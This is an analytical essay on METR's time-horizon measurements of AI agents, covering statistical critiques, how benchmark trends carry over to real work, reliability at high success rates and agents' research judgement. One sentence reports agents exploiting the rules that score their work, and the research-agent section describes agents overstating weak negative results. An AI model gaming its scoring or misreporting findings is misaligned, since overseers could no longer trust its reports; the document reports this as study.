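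The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks, and an agent may always succeed on some and always fail on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore score at least 0.67 on these tasks on the consistency scale from 0 to 1 introduced earlier. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. The expected share was about 60% if attempts at the same task were independent and the fitted curves were right. An agent with a 50% success rate will therefore often fail again when it retries a task it has failed.

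The people whose completion times set the task lengths knew little about the projects. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and someone who already knows the code could be much faster. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability* that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks from maintaining METR's code. An agent with an eight-hour horizon on such tasks might therefore replace less than an hour of an experienced colleague's time.

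Most organisations would want a success rate well above 80%, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Calculating one from the curve gives about 29 seconds for GPT-5. That figure is nearly worthless, because measuring it properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the estimate. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, which is a reasonable expectation that METR has not tested.

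### How well anyone knows the length of a long task

Planners care most about the newest agents, but those agents' horizons depend on the longest tasks, which METR has measured least well. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before, and the rest relied on estimates. No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

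METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, which was already close to the limit. Cotra gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Those bounds are about 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at the rate METR had measured since 2023. The extended suite released in November should help measure horizons of a working week, but Faisal says the lengths of the added tasks are also estimates.

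In a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Alexander Barry examined the error in recorded task lengths. Barry compared people who had completed the same task and calculated that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. For estimated lengths, the factor is four. These errors do not average out among the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be in that group if somebody overestimated its length. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which would make the best agents' measured horizons too high.

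Errors in the estimated task lengths may inflate the measured horizons, but nobody knows by how much. When Barry capped every task at eight hours, recent horizons fell by 10% to 15%. Barry also added extra noise to the lengths, saw how the results changed, and extrapolated back to data without noise. This suggested that the best models' 50% horizons should be about 30% lower, though Barry could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

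METR's estimates also have an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, and people who fail at a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, roughly as much as Barry's correction for noise lowers them. In the same analysis, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

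The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every agent's horizon doubles too, which shifts the trend line up on a logarithmic scale but leaves its slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. An error can change the slope only if it affects short and long tasks differently. ErnestScribbler identifies one such error that the public data cannot rule out: METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, an ordinary expert would need longer for those tasks than their recorded lengths imply, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the published one.

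### The shape of the curve

The formula assumes that success falls with task length along a particular S-shaped curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and each such failure counts heavily against the fit. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which crosses 80% success at shorter task lengths, and 50% at longer ones, than a steeper curve would.

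The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, an agent's measured horizon can fall when its performance improves. Barry demonstrated this with Opus 4.6 by changing the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. An agent with those results would be strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. METR (2026) had earlier described a similar problem at the other end, where getting better at hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

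The published 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 must have been a little over an hour, which implies a slope (β) of about 0.4, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5. Some of the difference may be real, but some surely comes from the fit. Barry compared how well the standard curve and about ten alternatives predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with the same slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that separate slopes mostly add noise.

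Other factors affect the estimate for Opus 4.6 just as much. Until March 2026, a bug in METR's software made all the curves slightly too flat. About 15% of the tasks are public, and the model did far better than its predecessor on the public research problems from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public task in the suite. Barry suspected that the model is simply good at optimisation problems and that a few tasks can change the result a lot.

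| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First published result, including the mistake | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected result | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as successes | 9 hours |
| Task lengths corrected for noise (rough estimate) | About 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

All these results lie inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR did not understate its uncertainty. But most of the reasonable changes lower the 50% horizon, and people usually quote the headline figure without the interval. Comparisons between neighbouring models are especially unreliable. As tdko pointed out, METR gave Opus 4.6 nearly triple the horizon of Opus 4.5 and then rated GPT-5.3 below GPT-5.2, which was probably noise.

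The 80% horizons may be less accurate than the 50% ones. Barry's alternatives raised them by up to a factor of two for recent models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) puts the error at about a factor of ten. The published figure is therefore a rough indication, and a trial is advisable for anyone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five.

Moss's main argument is that four reasonable statistical models of progress fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but very different forecasts. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR does not use a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential anyway. This last point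 supports Moss, because it means that exponential growth so far does not show that growth will stay exponential.

### Minutes and difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian ask whether tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI agents. They use item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each pupil from the same set of answers. Here the 228 tasks are the questions and 26 AI models are the pupils. Nguyen and Fithian then plot each task's estimated difficulty against the time humans need to complete it.

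Over most of the range, each doubling of the time a task takes a human adds about the same amount of difficulty for an agent, as METR's formula assumes. But difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is on average only slightly harder for an agent than a three-minute one. Extending an agent's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

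When Nguyen and Fithian let the curve follow this flat stretch, it predicted results on left-out families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. Horizons changed most for models of the GPT-4 period, which had METR horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so using METR's numbers makes little difference to a planner interested in today's agents.

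Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's line almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's line is therefore a good summary of the results, though it seems to track a model's overall ability on these tasks more faithfully than the length of task the model can do.

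This matters for extrapolation because if the relation between time and difficulty has one flat stretch, between two and 30 minutes, it may have others, or unusually steep ones, among tasks lasting weeks or months. The length of tasks an agent can complete could then grow quickly across a flat stretch or barely grow across a steep one, even if its underlying ability improved at a constant rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the straight line, and a standard fit would not reveal a departure from it.

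### Do equal steps on the chart mean equal progress?

Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection. Claims that progress is exponential or speeding up require a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A better score can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. For example, someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

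METR's time horizons are measured in a fixed unit, hours, but Lewis points out that they follow almost directly from the share of tasks that a model completes. Each extra six percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, one could report the same results as a sevenfold increase in the horizon every year or, less dramatically, as a steady gain of about 17 percentage points a year.

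Lewis thinks the exponential trend may come from people as much as from AI. The time a person needs rises exponentially as a task becomes harder for them, so a steady gain in an agent's ability would look like exponential growth in the human time it can match. Treating human time as a unit of capability leads to strange results. METR's figures at the time were 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than 293, so by this measure one new version advanced capability more than the whole earlier history of computing had.

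The argument refutes the claim that AI becomes twice as capable every few months, but it is a much weaker objection to using the chart for planning. An organisation with a job that takes an expert eight hours wants to know when agents will be able to do such jobs. It needs a reliable link between dates and task lengths, whether or not going from four hours to eight is as large a gain in capability as going from one minute to two. Measuring tasks in hours is also useful because the organisation pays for its experts' time.

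Lewis's explanation of the apparent acceleration in 2024 matters more in practice. METR's suite combines two quite different collections of tasks. The shortest quarter are mainly single steps of software work, while nearly all the rest come from HCAST, where an agent must complete many steps in a row. Small improvements have a much larger effect on long sequences. If an agent's chance of getting each step right rises from 99% to 99.5%, its results on one-step tasks barely change, but its chance of completing a task with 100 steps that all have to succeed rises from 37% to 61%. Agents whose ability improved at a constant rate could therefore seem to improve faster as they moved from the first collection to the second, and the trend bends at about that point.

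If Lewis is right, the acceleration of 2024 isn't evidence of a change in the pace of AI research. For planning, the rate measured since 2023 or 2024 is still the relevant one, because organisations are now considering agents for jobs with many steps. The older doubling time of seven months includes several years in which agents could manage only short tasks.

### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported finding is that the horizon of the best agents on software tasks has grown exponentially, and since 2023 has doubled about every three and a half to five and a half months. There is good evidence that errors in the human times have little effect on this rate. There is weaker evidence that the choice of tasks has little effect, because ErnestScribbler's variations all kept METR's tasks, and METR's own change of tasks in January changed the doubling time by a fifth. Barry also considers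 task selection the most important source of uncertainty in the horizons.

The level of an agent's horizon is much less certain than the rate of growth. It is sensible to allow for an error of a factor of two in either direction for a model in the middle of the range, and more for a model near the top. If the reported horizon is one working week, the true horizon may be two and a half days or two weeks, even on the kind of tasks METR uses.

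An error in the estimate of agents' current horizon shifts every predicted date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows the further ahead one plans. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, misjudging its current length by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, shifts each date by a little over four months. If a planner assumes a doubling time of seven months when the true one is 3.6, the predicted horizon will be too short by a factor of 2.3 after about nine months and by a factor of more than nine after two years. It is therefore worth testing agents carefully on one's own tasks when building something that takes a few months, but the doubling time matters more for something that takes two years.

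## Does the measured trend carry over to ordinary work?

Each task in METR's suite comes with complete instructions, everything the agent needs, and a program that checks whether the result is right. Few tasks at work have all three. A manager may not say exactly what they want, a colleague may change a file halfway through, and weeks can pass before anyone knows whether the work was good. An organisation that plans on METR's trend needs to know how much of it holds for such tasks.

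### How test tasks differ from work

METR's researchers have openly acknowledged that their tasks differ from ordinary work. The tasks require answers that a program can score, which leaves less room for judgement. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it seldom has to conserve a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

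Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, while writing a good research paper might score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and no model at the time succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. But performance improved at a similar pace at every level of messiness. This suggests that messiness lowers agents' success rates without slowing their improvement, at least on tasks much less messy than most real projects.

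Horizons also depend on the kind of work. When METR applied its method to other fields in 2025, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' vision was poor. Agents still improved quickly at computer use, reaching the human success rate on the OSWorld benchmark less than two years after its first results.

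Automatic scoring can also make an agent's work look more useful than it is. METR found in a March 2026 note, linked from its *Progress Report* (2026), that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench would not be merged into the project's main code. Maintainers also care whether new code is readable and fits the rest of the program, which a test for one bug doesn't check. Some of the fixes behind the 80.9% score on SWE-bench Verified would presumably have needed more work before anyone could use them.

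For its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on a similar experiment, which gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. These results show that agents are weak at such work today, but a single round can't show how fast they are improving.

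### The case against the METR graph

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the time-horizon chart. Witkin thinks the 30% result on messier tasks should have been METR's headline result, but finds worse problems in the human completion times.

For the HCAST tasks, which make up most of the original suite's longer problems, METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They made 563 attempts, and METR used 286 successful ones at 97 tasks, or about three per task. In 50 recordings that METR's staff watched, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took 25% to 75% of the time. On METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times as fast as hired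 ones.

Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so that slow workers earned more. This is less clear because METR also paid a bonus to whoever finished a task fastest, equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the average completion time. Spending an extra tenth of the average time therefore raised a person's expected pay only if it lowered their chance of being fastest by less than ten percentage points. With about three people competing on each task, working slowly could easily cost more than it earned.

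Defenders of the chart reply that if every recorded time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be equal. A specialist cannot do a one-minute task much faster than a newcomer, but might do a ten-hour task in a fraction of the time. Suppose specialists need one minute for the short task and one hour for the long one. The long task is then 5.9 doublings longer than the short one instead of 9.2, and a doubling time of 4.3 months becomes 6.7 months. Even with that large correction, the horizon would more than triple every year. ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could cause an error in the other direction.

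Agents may also have memorised some tasks or solutions that were public. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite. Of those, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. But in the later analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, using only private tasks reduced the horizon from 12 hours to a little over seven, so leakage is unlikely to explain most of the growth since 2019.

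Witkin is right that the vertical axis does not show how long a competent employee would need, but it doesn't follow that the chart is worthless. One reader replied that it clearly contains some signal, and that critics should predict where it will and won't generalise. AI companies have since published data that allow a rough test.

### Delegated work inside OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* examined how well coding agents did the work that the company's researchers gave them. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably take and assessed whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and left points off its trend chart if they were based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

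Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over the last six months of the data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. A success in these figures could therefore be the joint work of an agent and a researcher who kept correcting it.

OpenAI published new figures on 18 November using an updated method, this time for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

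| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rise is large, and the tasks were ones that people actually wanted done. But the figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warned that these choices may have changed. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose both rates had stayed constant, and researchers had delegated only the second kind of task in March. If monitoring had then grown to 39% of the total by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

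The mix of tasks may have shifted toward easier ones, because OpenAI's September report lists run monitoring among the uses that grew most between January and August. Sorting tasks by length does not correct for this, since a four-hour monitoring task may be much easier for an agent than four hours of programming. But people who trust their agents more also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. Without success rates for a fixed mix of tasks, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was stronger.

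In September, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This probably raised the measured success rate, because a classifier can most easily determine the outcome of tasks that are easy to check. If a third of all tasks had uncertain outcomes and the agents failed all of them, a measured rate of 46% would mean a true rate of 31%.

Agents can be valuable even when they fail more than half the time, as long as someone notices the failures with little effort. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Researchers interviewed for the same study still complained about the agents' poor research judgement.

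### Are real horizons tens of times shorter?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses AI companies' internal data to criticize forecasts based on benchmarks. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google, and says the gap is widening.

The longer horizon in each ratio was not measured by METR. It is converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into the time horizon a model with that score would normally have. The shorter horizon comes from the companies' records of their own staff's work. For the ratios of 33 and 41, Naam matches the models behind the two horizons.

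Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, by comparing the internal data with the most advanced models of 1 September. Those models had a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These ratios reflect both the gap between benchmarks and work and the gap between the best models and the ones the staff had used, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison.

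We can use OpenAI's November figures for a rough check. If we assume that the typical task length in each band is the geometric mean of the band's limits (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes), we can draw METR's success curve through the two points for each month and read off the horizons.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
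| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so Naam's estimate is plausible. But it depends heavily on the steepness of the curve, because it lies far below two hours, where the data in this calculation begin. If the October curve had been as steep as the March one, the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes. The slow growth that Naam stresses also appears only when the results are extrapolated to much shorter tasks, since success rates for both bands rose strongly.

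The 50% horizon needs less extrapolation. METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, or a working week, which is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. This gap is smaller than Naam's but still large.

Some of the gap may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and its own maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as these newcomers. OpenAI's September description mentions only the time "a human would take". If the classifier's estimates were for a researcher who already knew the code, this difference could account for most of the gap. The November figures also count a task as completed only if nobody intervened, and researchers sometimes intervene because they have changed their minds. But whatever the reason for the gap, the shorter horizon is the relevant one for an organisation with experienced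 staff, because it wants to know how much of their time an agent can replace.

One of the three objections to the argument that Naam lists is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This casts doubt on the exact ratios, but the comparison with METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra does not use the index and still shows a wide gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but hardly those of 33 and 41, which come from matched models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and what it has published is hard to compare. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings itself, and "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

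The remaining objection, that some delegated tasks are impossible, is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but researchers often don't know in advance whether something can be done. If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data had been impossible, the implied 80% horizon on the others would have been about 34 minutes instead of 16. That alone would halve a ratio like Naam's, but it would not close the gap. An organisation whose staff also delegate impossible tasks will see those failures in its own results.

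### METR's trial with experienced developers

The success rate of delegated tasks does not show whether people get more done. The best way to find out is to randomize when people may use AI tools. METR did this task by task with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's summary in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. METR's own benchmark would not have suggested a slowdown, since o3, a model from the same months, had a time horizon of nearly two hours.

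The widely reported slowdown applied to the AI tools of early 2025, so it does not show that later tools fail to help experts. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools.

METR (2026) reported in February that developers returning from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, so we can't be sure from these estimates alone that AI had started to help.

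METR believes the raw figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but the experiment would measure no saving if the developer withheld the tasks that AI speeds up.

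Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If a developer spends most of a two-hour task working on something else, the recorded time no longer shows how much work the task took. For these reasons METR now considers its original method unreliable. It thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but warns that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

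The slowdown therefore looks like a failure that went away in about a year, though nobody can say exactly when or why. The tools and models had improved, and the developers had gained practice. The people who benefited most from AI were also the least willing to work without it, which removed the comparison needed to measure the benefit. An organisation can expect the same difficulty if it doesn't record how long work takes without agents before its staff depend on them.

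METR's later studies avoid this problem but have others. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much time it saved them. The two can differ. If someone uses an agent to build an interactive data display that would not have been worth building by hand, the time it would have taken by hand overstates the benefit. The answers still depend on workers' self-assessments, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable. In July, METR (2026) still described accurately comparing researchers with and without AI as very difficult.

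On 5 November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based on the company's output instead of its workers' time. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure is also based on benchmark results, so it cannot show whether faster progress on benchmarks means faster progress at work.

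### A gap in level or in growth?

There is strong evidence that agents perform at a lower level on ordinary work than on METR's suite. They did worse on METR's messier tasks, and the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's delegated work is about 18 times shorter than METR's latest result. A factor of 18 is 4.2 doublings, which takes 15 months at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months and 21 months at the five months implied by OpenAI's figures. Agents might therefore manage a given length of task at work 15 to 21 months after they manage it on METR's suite.

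The evidence on growth is weaker and depends on the success rate required. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents seem to have improved somewhat more slowly than METR's trend, by a factor of 2.6 in seven months instead of 3.8. Changes in what researchers delegated could explain that difference or conceal a larger one. In METR's original study, progress was similar on messy and tidy tasks, which also suggests that the growth carries over reasonably well. At 80%, growth inside OpenAI may be far slower, as Naam argues, but that argument relies on a part of the curve with too little data. There is no series of measurements from which to calculate a growth rate for work that depends on judgement.

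A good forecast for individual tasks is not enough to predict how fast a whole process will speed up. On Substack, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against assuming that a delegated task is automated, or that a process is automated because tasks within it are. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. The findings in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, fit this view. Google found that parts of its AI research were becoming automated, but people remained involved and AI had not significantly accelerated the research from end to end.

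A company that wants agents to draft code for its engineers to check can reasonably use METR's trend with a delay of 15 to 21 months, then correct the delay after a trial on its own tasks. The same adjustment would be unsafe for a company that wants agents to handle customers' orders unattended. That company needs a success rate well above 80%, and nobody knows with any confidence how capable agents are at that level of reliability now or how fast they are improving.

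## Which failures have lasted or grown as models improved?

The company that wants agents to handle orders unattended is waiting for them to succeed at least 99% of the time. Agents are approaching that level more slowly than their benchmark scores suggest. Their research judgement has improved so little that evaluators struggle to find a trend. Some problems, such as agents exploiting the rules that score their work, appeared only once models became capable enough to cause them.

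### From half the time to nearly always

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. If the agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

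*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay with a half-life of *h*. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. An agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

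The formula is based on the idea that a task is a chain of steps and that failing any one of them ends the attempt, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An agent that now succeeds at a task half the time needs its horizon to grow by a factor of 69, or 6.1 doublings, to succeed 99% of the time. That takes 22 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 43 months at the older doubling time of seven months. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 3.3 doublings. These figures assume that the horizons at every success rate grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found similar doubling times for the 80% horizon (204 days) and the 50% horizon (207 days), but they had too few tasks to measure even a 95%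 horizon with confidence.

The formula is too optimistic about short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model that Ord considered, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, while the formula predicts 0.32. Ord attributed the difference to noise, but the ratio is about 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain because the model was close to the limit of what METR could measure. Still, if noise were the only cause, some models should have had ratios above 0.32.

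In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task. A new analysis of METR's data had added one adjustable number, *k*, to the model. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The analysis found values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. A person would therefore do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Because *k* hardly changed from one model to the next, success fell off with task length in much the same way for newer models as for older ones. Newer models had longer horizons because they failed less often at every stage of a task.

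| Assumed curve | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | 99% horizon divided by 50% horizon | Doublings needed to go from 50% to 99% | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 0.0145 | 6.1 | 22 |
| METR's curve, with GPT-5's slope | 0.18 | 0.0036 | 8.1 | 29 |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 0.15 | 0.0009 | 10.2 | 37 |

The three curves give 80% horizons within about a factor of two of each other, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. In Ord's own comparison, the last two curves differed by a factor of 20 at 99%. Both fit METR's data about equally well, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

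Two to three years is therefore a reasonable first estimate of how long agents will take to go from completing 50% of tasks of a given length to completing 99%. An organisation that starts counting when agents complete half of its own tasks of that length doesn't need to add time for the gap between tests and work. But it should also use the growth rate for work. OpenAI's data on delegated tasks imply a doubling time of five months, which makes the wait 31 to 51 months.

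### What happens inside a long task

Ord's revised view suggests that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is fairly unlikely to fail in the second. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves cannot establish this, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. The failure rate never changes within a task. The agent completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, well above the 25% that Ord's formula predicts, because nearly all its two-hour successes are on easy tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, or 0.21 of its 50% horizon, which is close to the measured ratios. The mismatch with Ord's formula may therefore come entirely from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility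 Ord mentioned in a footnote to the original essay.

Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's success rate rises only slightly as tasks shorten from 30 minutes to two. This probably adds to the effect by lowering the agent's 80% horizon.

Repeated runs help to separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, completing a task four times in a row is as hard as completing one four times as long, so requiring four successes should cut the 50% horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's (2026) analysis of METR's data, which found that it shrinks by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Repeating a task is therefore considerably easier for an agent than working on one four times as long. Organisations can expect agents to become dependable at short, repetitive jobs well before long ones.

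In Zhao's model, the same result implies that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Ord's conclusion. But both interpretations assume that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with chains of simple sums, in which each answer feeds into the next. The small open model Qwen3-8B got 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when the same steps began a 48-step task.

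The assumption therefore failed, and it also failed on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, which scored 32 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. On Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, and asking for more answers made little difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the loss. Both models are far weaker than today's best, and adding numbers is very different from running a project. Still, the experiments suggest an easy precaution: splitting a long job into parts and giving the agent only the material it needs for each.

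*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the 2026 study that introduced the consistency score, measured the reliability of 14 models directly on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the study doesn't show whether the newest agents are more reliable. METR's agents usually either always succeeded or always failed at a given task, so an organisation may already be able to find tasks on which an agent with a low average success rate almost never fails. But showing with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task would take at least 299 trials, even if the agent never failed.

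### Research judgement

Agents have made less visible progress at deciding what is worth doing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with two unpublished papers, which led AI as Normal Technology to conclude that agents cannot yet do such research. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

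The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote complete papers, and people had to fix only one technical problem for them, a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. These AI researchers were too pessimistic about a kind of failure that has been disappearing.

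Kirgis and colleagues sort the remaining failures into five groups. The two agents misjudged what counts as publishable, rejecting good hypotheses after tests on tiny or hand-picked datasets and then presenting the negative results as findings. They responded to criticism of the research design by adding caveats instead of changing the design. They rarely abandoned a poor approach, and both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They managed time and money badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They lost track of instructions, and each submitted a paper over the page limit.

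The study is small, and the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the papers. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so they were probably not specific to the original model or harness.

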